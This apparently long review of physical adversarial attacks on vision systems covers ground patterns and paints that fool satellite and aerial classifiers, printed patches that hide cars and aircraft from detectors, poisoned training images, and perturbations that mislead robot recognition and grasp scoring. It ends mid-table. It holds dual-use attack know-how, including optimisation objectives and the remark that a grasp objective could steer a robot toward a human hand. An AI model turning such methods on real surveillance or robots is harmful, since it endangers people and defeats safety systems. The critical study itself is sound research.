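minimise the sum over views i of: J(θ, xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ(r), ℓ) + λ·d(xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ(r))

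Here xᵢ is one view of the place, tᵢ(r) is the pattern resized for that view, ⊕ means laying the pattern over the image, and ℓ is the target label. The penalty d is larger when the pattern's colours differ strongly from the ground underneath or when the pattern does not follow strong edges such as rooflines. The method is close to expectation over transformation, but it uses real photographs from different dates instead of simulated changes in the scene.

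The team chose crop field, hospital, office building and park as target labels before running the attack. They designed each pattern using either the first view in the sequence or the first four views.

| Width of square | Views used in design | Images given the target label | Images given any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
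| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Larger squares and more design views both helped, but the targeted success rates are hard to interpret. Czaja and colleagues measured success across each whole sequence, apparently including the views used to design the pattern. In a sequence of eight views, a pattern that worked only on its four design views would still score 50%. The 53.1% result is therefore weak evidence that a pattern would keep producing the target label on later passes.

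The total error rates are more informative about later passes. Squares designed on one view caused errors in 38% to 51% of images. Because that view made up at most an eighth of a sequence, the squares must have disrupted many views that were not used in the design. Some of those errors may not be due to the optimised colours, because an opaque square in the middle of a scene can hide the building that gives the scene its label. The experiments did not include a plain square for comparison. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, made such comparisons for patches on vehicles seen from the air. They found that most of the apparent success against object detectors came from the presence of any added object.

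The attack's success also depended on how many pixels the square filled. The software resized every scene to 229 pixels across before classification, so a 50-metre square spans about 57 pixels in a scene 200 metres wide and only 11 in a scene one kilometre wide. The attack tended to fail on stadiums, shopping malls and amusement parks, which usually fill large scenes. Small misalignments also affected the result. At one helipad, the pattern made the classifier label one view "office building", which was not the target label, but the classifier labelled a very similar second view correctly.

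Czaja and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation and described the work as preliminary. The simulation left out several obstacles they had listed. Each element of the pattern could take any red, green and blue value, whether or not a paint of that colour exists. The simulation adjusted the pattern's size from view to view but not its brightness or contrast, so haze and changing sunlight affected the surroundings but not the pattern. It also assigned each pixel entirely to either the pattern or the scene, with no blending at the edges. All of these choices probably make the attack look easier than it would be outdoors.

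### How many pixels a pattern fills

Shrestha and colleagues give a formula for how much of a pattern's detail a camera can record. A pattern with R elements across a width of s metres, seen at a ground sample distance of g metres, has

ρ = R·g / s

elements across each image pixel. They treat detail finer than two elements per pixel as lost, because the sensor averages it away. The largest square in the 2018 experiment had 100 elements across 50 metres. At half a metre per pixel, ρ is 1, and each element gets a pixel of its own. At 10 metres per pixel, ρ is 20, and every pixel averages 400 elements into one colour.

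Sentinel-2 has four bands at 10 metres, six at 20 metres and three at 60 metres, according to NASA. Commercial images are much sharper. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) used satellite images with pixels of 0.3 or 0.5 metres in its tests. A 50-metre square is about 5 pixels wide in Sentinel-2's sharpest bands and 100 pixels wide in a 0.5-metre image.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels across the square | Pixels in the square |
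|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 167 | about 27,800 |
| 0.5 m | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 m (finest Sentinel-2 bands) | 5 | 25 |
| 20 m | 2.5 | about 6 |
| 60 m | 0.8 | less than 1 |

The square fills 25 whole pixels only if its edges line up with the pixel grid. If the edges are parallel to the grid but offset from it, only 16 pixels lie entirely inside the square, and 20 more around the border mix the pattern with its surroundings. The mixture changes whenever the grid shifts. At half a metre per pixel, the same misalignment leaves 99 by 99 pixels entirely inside the square.

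An attacker can respond by using larger blocks of uniform colour. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to deal with the way colours mix as a camera moves away from a patch. They grouped neighbouring pixels into uniform regions while optimising the patch, which made it more effective at different distances. However, they were attacking systems that detect people. Larger blocks also cannot restore the choices an attacker loses at low resolution. A square of 25 pixels with three colour channels gives the attacker 75 numbers to choose, compared with 30,000 for the same square at half a metre per pixel.

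The size of pattern needed to fool a Sentinel-2 classifier is unknown, because it depends on the size of the image chip as well as the number of pixels. A EuroSAT chip is 640 metres wide, so a 50-metre square covers only 0.6% of its area. Most tests of patches on overhead images do not settle this, because they set the patch size as a share of the image. *PatchZero* (2022), which proposes a defence against patches, used squares of 100 by 100 pixels that covered 9% of each image. A square covering 9% of a EuroSAT chip would be about 190 metres wide, or 3.7 hectares. A square of 100 by 100 Sentinel-2 pixels would be one kilometre wide, which is larger than the chip.

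Sentinel-2's free global imagery is therefore a poor target for anyone who controls only a roof or a car park. The owner of a large farm or plantation might have enough land, but would still have to contend with 13 spectral bands and an operator who can compare images taken every five days. Commercial imagery is more vulnerable because a quarter of a hectare fills thousands of pixels, but at that resolution a human analyst could also see the pattern.

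### A painted pattern that imitates cloud

In the most detailed later study, *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker a realistic choice of materials. They attacked a small network of the kind that flew on PhiSat-1, an ESA satellite. The network labels each scene "cloudy" or "not cloudy" on board, and the satellite transmits only the clear ones to save bandwidth. A pattern that makes the network label a clear scene "cloudy" would keep the image from reaching the ground.

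The team measured the reflectance of 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer and converted the measurements to Sentinel-2's 13 bands. Each pixel of the pattern had to be a mixture of these paints. The search adjusted the mixtures to raise the detector's confidence that 2,000 clear scenes were cloudy, while randomly rotating and moving the pattern and varying its brightness. An optional term kept the mixtures close to existing paints. Another made the pattern resemble hills or desert in visible light, which was possible because the detector relied on only three bands, one of them near-infrared.

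Each scene was 512 pixels wide at 20 metres per pixel, and the pattern measured 100 by 100 pixels, just under 4% of the scene's area. The table gives results for 400 clear scenes that the team had not used in the search.

| Pattern | Clear scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any reflectance allowed | 3% |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% |
| Mixtures close to existing paints | 19% |
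| Same, camouflaged as hills | 28% |
| Same, camouflaged as desert | 37% |

Restricting the attacker to real paints weakened the attack only slightly when the detector used three bands. A detector trained on all 13 bands still labelled 96% of the scenes correctly, even against a new pattern Du and colleagues designed for it. Making the three-band network larger helped far less, with two larger versions reaching accuracies of 25% and 38%. Du and colleagues suggest that 13 bands are harder to manipulate at once than three. They did not test a pattern with unrestricted reflectance against the 13-band detector, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the limits of paint and how much from the network itself.

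A real pattern would probably do even worse against such a detector. One of the 13 bands is for detecting cirrus, according to eoPortal's *copernicus sentinel 2*. Water vapour absorbs so much light at that wavelength that very little from the ground reaches the sensor, yet the simulated pattern could change this band like any other. The paint values may also be wrong, because the team multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight, whereas the satellite data they compared it with were expressed as reflectance, with the sunlight divided out.

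The pattern's size is the larger obstacle. At 20 metres per pixel, it would cover a square two kilometres wide, or 400 hectares. An attacker could not simply split it across smaller plots, because four squares of half the width, with the same total area, were much less effective. The detector still labelled 62% of scenes correctly when the squares were close together and 87% when they were far apart.

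Du and colleagues tested only digitally because, they said, they could not coordinate a satellite's operation with the display of a pattern and could not afford to build a pattern of that size. They noted that some solar farms and airports are larger. The coordination problem applies mainly to a detector on board a satellite. Sentinel-2 photographs all land every five days and its images are free, so a team with enough land could test a classifier that runs on the ground without controlling the satellite.

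### Patterns planted before training

Lanier and colleagues tried a different use of ground patterns, to poison training data. An attacker could lay a pattern on empty sites before an operator collects training images. The classifier might learn to associate the pattern with "no building", and the attacker could later hide a building by putting the pattern on its roof. The attacker would never need access to the operator's files.

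The team simulated the attack with satellite images of Shanghai. They added patterns to between 1% and 30% of the training images, always at sites without buildings. They then placed patterns on roofs in the test images, using software that detects building outlines so that each pattern stayed within its roof. The attack barely worked, even in the most successful of the eight cases, where accuracy fell to 89% of its normal level. In the other seven, accuracy stayed at 96% of normal or above. Adding patterns to more of the training images did not reliably strengthen the attack.

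Lanier and colleagues suggest that their patterns varied too much from image to image for the network to learn them. They also suspect that learning the patterns would have helped the network little, because it could already recognise an empty site by the absence of buildings. Each pattern was an adversarial patch designed on another network, so the result also gives some reason to doubt that roof-sized patches transfer easily between classifiers.

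### The missing test from orbit

Researchers still test these attacks mostly in simulation. A survey in *IEEE Geoscience and Remote Sensing Magazine* (2023) observed that research on adversarial examples concentrated on digital attacks and left out physical constraints. *ColorFD* (2026), which proposes a physical attack on object detectors, still described the testing of such attacks as mostly digital. Some recent work on scene classifiers doesn't use ground patterns at all. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, used simulated fog. The closest physical evidence is in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), for which Du, Chen and colleagues photographed car-sized printed patches from a drone and a tall building.

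## Do printed patches hide objects from cameras overhead?

Printed patches have hidden cars from an object detector in images taken from a height of 40 to 60 metres. However, the best evidence comes from one experiment on three cars, and patches failed completely in a separate test from a higher-flying drone. Software usually discards detections whose objectness score is below a cutoff, such as 0.5, so an attacker can hide a car by lowering its score below that cutoff.

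### A patch on the roof or around the car

In their 2021 car experiment, Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector they had retrained on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. They knew the model's weights and chose in advance two places to hide the cars. One was a side street, which they photographed from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other was a car park, which they photographed from a drone at 60 metres. They took several hundred pictures of each place and used them to design patches for that place alone.

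The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres. The other layout used three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so a driver could park inside the pattern without putting anything on the car. The team did not try the strips in the car park because the cars there stood too close together.

For both layouts, the search looked for the pattern P that would

minimise: S(P) + δ·N(P) + γ·V(P)

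S is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image with the pattern in place. N measures how far the pattern's colours are from colours a printer can reproduce. V adds up the colour differences between neighbouring points, which favours smooth patterns over fine speckle that a distant camera would not resolve. The constants δ and γ set the balance among the three terms. At each step, the software varied the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast, as in expectation over transformation.

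### What printing changed

Du and colleagues first pasted the patches into test images digitally, then printed them and filmed three cars. The table gives the share of the original objectness score that remained with the patch. For the printed patches, each figure compares one car's average scores in video with and without the patch, in one set of conditions.

| Place and layout | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, printed |
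|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 71% | 29% | 20–34% |
| Side street, strips | 78% | 19% | 43%, 75% |
| Car park, roof | 49% | 12% | 21%, 51%, 75% |

The strips did best in digital tests, cutting scores by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch on the same street, but the roof patch did better in print. A roof patch stays aligned with the car as it moves, while strips on the ground depend on how accurately someone places them and parks between them. The printed comparison is limited because it covers the strips on only two cars, both parked in the sun.

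A lower score does not always hide the car. In the team's example images, cars without patches scored above 0.9. A car that starts at 0.9 must lose more than 44% of its score to fall below a cutoff of 0.5. Nine of the eleven average reductions for printed patches are that large. The other two, both for the white car, would leave it at about 0.67, and the detector would still report it. Du and colleagues put the range of reductions at 25% to 85%, but the largest average reduction in their results is 80%.

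The experiments did not include a car with a random printed pattern, so the measured effect of the printed patches includes whatever effect any large poster would have. Digital tests with random patterns give a rough idea of the size of that effect. On the side street, a random digital pattern on the roof left 71% of the score, while the printed patches left at most 34%, so the optimised design almost certainly mattered. The car park results are much weaker evidence. A random digital pattern left 49% of the score there, and the printed patches on the grey and white cars left at least that much. Only the blue car's score fell further, and it was visibly lower than the others' before the attack.

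### A repeat that is only partly new

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital comparison on the side street and added a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. They also reported mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses real cars or reports false ones. It was 56% without any patch.

| Layout | Cut in objectness: optimised | Cut in objectness: random | Precision left: optimised | Precision left: random |
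|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 73% | 29% | 6% | 20% |
| Three strips | 86% | 21% | 7% | 27% |
| Two strips | 67% | 16% | 11% | 40% |

The objectness figures are close to those from 2021. The attack looks less impressive on precision, because a random roof pattern alone caused 36 of the 50 percentage points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns. This is true for the two-strip layout, where the random pattern caused 17 of the 45 points lost, but not for the roof.

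The choice of measure also affects their conclusion about weather. Like Du and colleagues, they found that adding simulated rain, fog and snow during design made the patches worse at lowering objectness. Yet for every layout, these patches lowered precision more than ordinary ones did, whether or not the test images included weather, so it is unclear whether designing for bad weather helps an attacker. Moderately smooth patterns lowered objectness the most, by about 80%, compared with 47% for very smooth patterns and 33% for those designed without a smoothness term.

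Woo and Lee report the same physical experiment as Du and colleagues did in 2021. They describe filming three cars with printed patches, but the caption of their results table cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven averages match the 2021 values to three decimal places. Their totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames are also exactly the sums of the 2021 frame counts with and without patches. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du and colleagues as showing that patches work in print, and Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a large gap between digital and printed results, but both citations rest on the same measurements.

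### The desert test that failed

An independent test gave a very different result. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues fixed a printed patch 1.2 metres wide to the roof of a Jeep. They filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres, as it drove around a desert property in California. They ran the footage through four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector and found no frame in which the patch worked as intended.

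The same printed patches caused many false detections in close-up phone pictures, and patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the prints themselves were not at fault. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the problem was scale. One of their patches was 160 pixels wide and designed on satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels, so it represented an object 48 metres across. The print was 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking the patch by only about a tenth removed its effect. Hartnett and colleagues varied the size of only one patch during design, whereas Du and colleagues had scaled theirs to roughly its real size in the scene.

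The desert patches also had a different purpose from those of Du and colleagues, which lowered objectness to hide a car. They raised the detector's overall error, mostly by producing many false detections. Even in digital tests, this did not always hide the vehicles. On drone images of a military vehicle, a patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, but average recall, which reflects how many of the real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The desert test is therefore good evidence that patches are fragile when the attacker misjudges their apparent size, but weaker evidence about patches designed to hide a vehicle at a known distance.

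### Aircraft and patterned backgrounds

Aircraft are bigger than cars and often stand in the open, so an attacker has more room for patches. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, compared patches placed on aircraft with patches placed beside them, using ten detectors. They optimized the patches to lower the average objectness of all detections instead of the highest one, which made the patches more effective in most comparisons. The table shows average precision for six of the detectors, as a percentage of the result on unaltered images. The attacker knew the detector in each case.

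| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 6% | 21% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 59% | 65% |
| YOLOv5n | 95% | 84% | 39% |
| YOLOv5x | 97% | 74% | 63% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 33% | 30% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 74% | 58% |

YOLOv2 almost stopped finding aircraft, but the later YOLO models and the Swin Transformer kept most of their precision when the patch was on the aircraft. Against those newer models, a patch beside the aircraft usually worked better. An attack's success against an old detector can therefore poorly predict the risk to a newer one, even when the attacker has the newer model's weights.

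The physical part of the benchmark was small. The team photographed printed patches and inserted the photographs into aerial images. They also filmed scale-model aircraft from several angles and distances. Detection scores fell sharply in the examples shown, but these examples do not establish a success rate. The team never placed a printed patch on or beside a full-size aircraft.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, optimised the whole background around an aircraft, with no pattern on the aircraft itself. They printed the patterns, stood model aircraft on them and tested 20 detectors. A background designed against YOLOv3 lowered that detector's score for the model aircraft from 0.90 to 0.01. With the team's earlier patches, the score was 0.85 when the patches were on the aircraft and 0.77 when they were beside it. The background designed against the Swin Transformer lowered its score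 from almost 1 to 0.02.

In digital tests, the same backgrounds were often weaker than the earlier patches, the opposite of what happened with strips around cars. This is probably because the pattern sat next to a real aircraft in the digital images, while in the physical tests the model aircraft stood on top of it. Digital and printed results are comparable only when the object and pattern are arranged the same way in both. The physical comparison also didn't include a sheet with a random pattern, so some of the effect may come from replacing a plain surface with a busy one.

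How well a background worked against other detectors depended heavily on which detector was used to design it. The YOLOv3 design also cut the Swin Transformer's score to 0.06, but a design made with YOLOv2 barely affected the larger YOLOv5 models, which scored about 0.89 with it and 0.90 without it. An attacker who could not test the pattern on the real detector would not know which result to expect.

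### Newer detectors and stricter controls

Shrestha and colleagues tested an optimised 2-metre decal on vehicles in a simulated city, using four detectors, including the more recent YOLOv8n. The decal hid 3% to 5% of the vehicles that a detector had found before the attack. An ordinary, unoptimised decal of the same size hid 1% to 5%. Optimising the pattern added at most 1.8 percentage points, even against the detector whose weights the team had used to design it. Another version, which could use colours that the printer could not reproduce, added at most 2.6 points.

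The printable decal was harder to design than the patches of 2021. It could use only colours that the team had measured from a real printer, it had to resemble an existing design, and it had to work on vehicles not used in the search. A further test on a segmentation model shows the effect of that last requirement. When the team fitted a separate decal to each of 24 images, every attack succeeded. A single decal for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images, or 58% without the printing limits. The patches of Du and colleagues were between these two cases in difficulty, since each had to work in only one place and from roughly one height.

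The team also printed the decal for model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying at about 20 to 50 metres. None of the 21 attacks in that range succeeded. If the true success rate were 13%, 21 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The simulation predicted 12%, so the physical test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack.

### How many pixels a car roof fills

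According to Hartnett and colleagues, each pixel spans 0.3 metres of ground in xView, a collection of satellite images, and 0.15 metres in the aerial car images on which Du and colleagues trained their detector. Given its dimensions, the patch would cover so few pixels in a satellite image that little of its detail would be recorded.

| Ground sample distance | Roof patch, in pixels | One ground strip, in pixels |
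|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 7.9 × 5.6 | 21 × 1.3 |
| 0.3 m | 4.0 × 2.8 | 11 × 0.7 |
| 0.5 m | 2.4 × 1.7 | 6.4 × 0.4 |

At 0.3 metres per pixel, the roof patch covers about 4 by 3 pixels. Usually only six pixels are entirely inside it, and the rest mix its colours with the car's paint. A ground strip is narrower than a pixel, so every pixel along it also contains road. The drone results therefore do not by themselves show that the patches would work against satellites.

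Comparing drones and satellites by camera resolution can also exaggerate the difference between them, because software may shrink an image before the detector receives it. Woo and Lee reduced every image to 256 pixels across. If such an image showed 40 metres of street, each pixel would cover about 16 centimetres, and the roof patch would span roughly 8 by 5 pixels. In a sharp satellite image, the patch would be half as many pixels wide, a much smaller loss than the difference in altitude suggests.

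In a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, decal attacks on one segmentation model succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Based on their camera settings, the decal was still roughly 23 to 28 pixels wide in the higher range. It would be less than 7 pixels wide in a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels.

An attacker could also avoid fine detail. *ColorFD* proposes several small squares, each in a single colour, for attacks on remote-sensing detectors whose weights the attacker doesn't know. A plain square loses less than an intricate pattern when pixels average its colours, but it must still be large enough to fill some pixels, so aircraft are more plausible targets from orbit than cars. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a sheet 10 metres wide beside an airliner would span 33 pixels, about eight times the length of the car-roof patch.

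## How can a robot be made to misrecognise an object or choose a bad grasp?

A robot arm usually works close to its camera, so the loss of detail that weakens patches seen from the air matters much less. An attacker can make the robot misidentify an object or rank a poor grip above a good one, or can alter the object's shape so that a sensible grip fails. Most of the evidence on the first two attacks comes from edited images. To test altered shapes, researchers have 3D-printed the objects and had real robots try to lift them.

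### A detergent bottle that becomes a cup

Melis and colleagues attacked the recognition system of the iCub, which feeds features from a fixed network into small classifiers. Splitting the system this way does not stop a gradient attack. If z stands for the features and f for one classifier's score, the chain rule gives

∇ₓf = (∂f/∂z)·(∂z/∂x)

The factor ∂z/∂x depends only on a standard pretrained network, which an attacker could probably download, but ∂f/∂z depends on what this particular robot has learned. The experiments assumed that the attacker also knew what the robot had learned.

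For a targeted attack, the team looked for the altered image x′ that would

maximise: f_t(x′) − (highest score of any other object), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ d

where t is the object the attacker wants the robot to report and d is the budget. The attack spends the whole budget on making the wrong answer as confident as possible, which makes it harder to defend against.

In one example, a barely visible perturbation made the system label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. In another, the team changed only the pixels on the bottle's printed label. This perturbation was easier to see, because with fewer pixels to alter, each had to change more, but an attacker could in principle print it as a sticker.

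The team did not print the sticker. They argued that a printed version would probably work, citing the printed images of Kurakin and colleagues and a study in which patterned glasses fooled face recognition. These results support the claim less than they seem to, because the search fitted the sticker to a single cropped picture of the bottle and, unlike expectation over transformation, did not simulate other angles or lighting. A robot that saw the bottle from a slightly different angle might well have identified it correctly.

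The main tests used images from the robot's own cameras, showing four examples of each of seven kinds of object, such as cups and plates, for 28 objects in all. A simpler version used one object of each kind. Melis and colleagues gradually raised the limit on how much the attack could change an image and plotted the resulting accuracy. Accuracy fell at about the same rate for the linear classifier that the iCub normally uses and for a more flexible one that compares an image's features with stored training examples.

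The similar curves suggest that the weakness lies mainly in the features, and a further measurement supports this. The team altered each training image by an ℓ2 distance of 10, once in a random direction and once along the gradient. The random change moved the features by 0.022 on average, and the adversarial change by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. The features of an attacked image may therefore already resemble those of something else before they reach the classifier.

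### Letting the robot decline to answer

Melis and colleagues also proposed a defence that leaves the large network unchanged. It uses the flexible classifiers, whose scores fall as an image's features move away from the training examples. The robot accepts the highest-scoring object only if its score is above zero. Otherwise it rejects the image and can ask its human teacher for the right name.

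With this rule, accuracy fell more slowly as the budget grew, and it even rose under very small perturbations. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images land in regions of feature space with almost no training examples, so the robot rejects them. The rise makes sense only if rejecting an altered image counts as a correct answer. That is reasonable for safety, since the robot does not act on a wrong label, but the detergent stays on the table until a person steps in, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to interrupt the work.

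The rule fails when the attacker can make larger changes to the image, because the features then move into a region full of training examples of another object. Once the bottle's features look like a cup's, the cup classifier gives them a high score, and no threshold can reject the altered bottle without also rejecting real cups. Melis and colleagues conclude that a full solution would have to change the large network, for instance by training it so that small changes in pixels cause only small changes in features.

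Accuracy under attack improved considerably when the team set a stricter threshold, at which each classifier would wrongly reject an additional 5% of the images of its own object, but mistakes on ordinary images also increased. The attack was designed to widen the gap between two scores, and it pushed the winning score above zero only as a side effect. An attacker who targeted the threshold directly might therefore need a smaller budget.

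### How a grip gets its score

Many grasping systems choose a grip by quality scores alone, without identifying the object. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) describes an influential example, which uses a network trained to predict from a depth image whether a grip would hold reliably. The training data contained 6.7 million simulated 3D views generated from 1,500 digital models of objects. Each view was paired with a grip and a quality value calculated from physics. To pick something up, the software samples pairs of contact points on opposite sides of the object, and the network ranks them.

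Later systems often skip the sampling. *Antipodal Robotic Grasping using Generative Residual Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) introduced GR-ConvNet, a network that produces three maps the size of the image. At every pixel, the maps give a quality score, the angle of the gripper, and how wide it should open. The robot finds the pixel with the highest score and uses the angle and width given there.

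In both designs the robot uses the scores only to choose among grips, so a large fall in one score may not stop it from lifting the object. Suppose the robot scores a mug's handle at 0.95, its rim at 0.90 and its rounded base, a poor grip, at 0.30. An attack that cuts the handle's score to 0.60 makes the robot grip the rim instead, and it still lifts the mug. To make the robot drop the mug, the attacker must push the handle and rim scores below 0.30 or raise the base's score above 0.95.

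### One pixel or one small sphere

In *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks*, Alharthi and Brandão (2024) directly attacked the grasp quality scores that a network predicts. According to *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the digital attack changed the intensity of a single pixel, and the physical attack placed a barely visible sphere in the scene. Both attacks lowered the predicted scores.

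A one-pixel attack changes a single pixel by a large amount, whereas the usual ℓ∞ budget allows small changes to every pixel. This could matter to a network that reads depth, because a single wrong value looks like a spike or a hole in the surface, and a spike in the path of a gripper's finger resembles an obstacle. A tiny sphere is a natural physical version of this attack, because a working depth camera would record it as a similar bump. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* that networks combining colour and depth tend to react more strongly to depth.

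These attacks are good evidence that quality scores are unstable, but a lower score does not necessarily mean the robot will fail to pick up the object, as the mug example shows.

### Raising a score to protect a hand

Scores can also be pushed up, and the most detailed robot experiments that did this were meant to protect people. A network that has learned to grasp unfamiliar objects may treat a human hand as one of them. It may also choose an object right beside the hand, so that the opening gripper strikes the fingers. *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (Li, Beuran and Chong, 2025) presents QFAAP, a method that uses an adversarial patch to steer the robot away from such grasps.

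They first optimised a patch on a collection of grasping images, with the network's weights fixed, to

minimise: −mean(Q_in) + 0.1·var(Q_in) + 0.5·|min Q_in − max Q_out| + 0.1·V

Q_in is the set of quality scores inside the patch, and Q_out is the set outside it. The first two terms make the scores inside high and even. The third raises the lowest score inside to the level of the highest score outside, and V makes the pattern smoother.

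While the robot works, software finds the outline of the hand in each camera frame and fills it with the patch. A few gradient steps then adapt the patch to the hand's current shape, changing it by at most 8/255. The network gives the hand a very high grasp score and lowers the scores of objects touching it or very close to it. Li and a co-author had noticed the same effect between ordinary objects in earlier work. The software then sets the hand's own score to zero, and the robot takes the best grip that remains. The pattern exists only in the robot's copy of the image, so nobody has to print or wear it.

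In the first robot test, a hand came within half a centimetre of the higher-scoring of two objects. The unmodified network chose the other object in 13% of trials. Setting the hand's score to zero without the patch raised that rate only to 15%, because the object beside the hand kept its high score. QFAAP raised it to 88%. The team then counted collisions with hands in scenes with more objects.

| Method | Collisions, 10 objects (100 grasps) | Collisions, 30 objects (150 grasps) |
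|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 62% | not tested |
| Hand's score set to zero | 58% | not tested |
| Zero zone widened by 10 pixels | not tested | 51% |
| Zone of 15 pixels with fading scores | not tested | 37% |
| QFAAP | 16% | 13% |

The comparison with the wider zones depends on their width. Li and colleagues kept them narrow to avoid taking up too much of the robot's working area, and broader zones might have prevented more collisions. Placing a hand beside the best object is also a deliberately hard test. Even so, QFAAP left roughly one collision in every seven grasps, too many for it to be the only safeguard.

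The effect fades quickly with distance. In trials with 39 objects, the robot avoided the object near the hand 93% of the time when the two touched, 81% when they were half a centimetre apart, 48% at one centimetre and 17% at two. The 17% is close to the unmodified network's rate in the first test. A gripper opening around an object two centimetres from a hand could still hit the hand.

The most important finding for an attacker is that a robot arm acts on altered scores. Someone who could edit the camera images might use the same objective to make an object next to a hand the highest-scoring target. The experiments support this only for an attacker who knows the network, since Li and colleagues optimised each patch on the network it would mislead. Even then, on one set of images, 99% of the patch area scored above 0.5 with one network but only 27% did with another.

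The results provide little evidence about how a printed version would perform, because the team used the patch only digitally and did not prepare it for changes in lighting or viewing angle. Printed patches have disrupted real robots in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), but those robots used a single network to turn images into movements. An attacker with access to the training data could instead plant a trigger in the training images. Li (2026) did this in *Safe AI-Powered Visual Grasping for Human-Robot Interaction*, and the network then gave high scores to things that looked like the trigger.

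### Shapes that are hard to hold

A grip can also fail when the camera and the network have done nothing wrong. A finger pushes partly into the surface it touches and partly along it. If f⊥ is the part of the force pressing into the surface and f_t the part running along it, the finger holds without sliding as long as

f_t ≤ μ·f⊥

where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.6, the push may lean up to 31 degrees away from perpendicular, because the tangent of 31 degrees is about 0.6. Two parallel fingers push straight towards each other, so they slide off if the surfaces they meet tilt more than that. Someone who wants an object to slip can leave most of it alone and tilt only the small areas where fingers are likely to press.

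Roboticists use "adversarial" both for objects optimised against a particular network and for objects that are hard for any gripper to grasp. *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping* (2018) uses the second meaning for eight 3D-printed test objects with many curved and sloping surfaces. Nobody optimised them against the network under test. How hard such shapes are to grasp also depends on the planner. In *A Multi-Level Similarity Approach for Single-View Object Grasping* (2025), GraspNet, a widely used grasping network, completed 40% of the tasks with a headphone, an adapter cable and a camera gimbal, while a planner that borrows grips from similar known shapes completed 90%.

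Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, optimised shapes to create what they called adversarial grasp objects, which are physically similar to a given object but much less graspable for a particular grasping system. They tried three methods. Two of them move, randomly or systematically, the corners of surface facets that face in opposite directions, where parallel fingers would press. In the third, a generative network proposes whole shapes and learns from those that are hardest to grasp. The table shows how much each method reduced graspability, as measured by an earlier version of Dex-Net.

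| Method | Intersecting cylinders | Intersecting prisms | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to facets | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Systematic changes to facets | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| Generative network | 22% | 36% | 17% |

The systematic changes did no better than the random ones on any of the shapes, so optimisation seems to have added little beyond roughening the right surfaces. The generative network was clearly better only on prisms. Wang, Tseng and colleagues 3D-printed some of the shapes, and tests with a real robot confirmed that all three methods made objects harder to grasp.

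These objects have to resist many possible grips at once. A different team, Wang, Han and colleagues, argues that this often requires strange shapes that a person would notice. Their method, AdvGrasp, has the easier goal of deforming an object until one grip that worked on it no longer holds.

### Weight, torque and the force of a grip

To hold an object still, the fingers must cancel both the forces and the torques that act on it. A torque is a twisting effect, equal to a force multiplied by its sideways distance from the axis of rotation. Engineers combine a force and a torque into one list of six numbers, called a wrench. A grip can hold the object against gravity if

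w₁ + w₂ + … + w_gravity = 0

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the wrenches from the fingers. AdvGrasp's first target is lift capability, which is the object's weight divided by the finger force needed to balance it. A high value means that a light squeeze is enough.

A 1 kg object weighs 9.8 newtons (N). If two fingers squeeze it horizontally and the friction coefficient μ is 0.6, each finger can support up to 0.6 N of weight for every newton of squeeze. To hold the object, each finger must therefore squeeze with a force F of at least 9.8 / (2 × 0.6), or 8.2 N.

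This is enough if the centre of mass lies on the grip axis, the line between the two fingertips. If it lies a distance d to one side, gravity also tries to rotate the object around that line, with a torque of 9.8·d. Soft fingertips resist the rotation with a torque of up to γ·F each, where γ depends on the friction and the size of the contact area. For a flat round pad two centimetres across, γ is about 0.004 metres, so the squeeze must also satisfy

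F ≥ 9.8·d / (2 × 0.004)

| Distance of centre of mass from grip axis | Squeeze to carry the weight | Squeeze to prevent rotation | Squeeze required |
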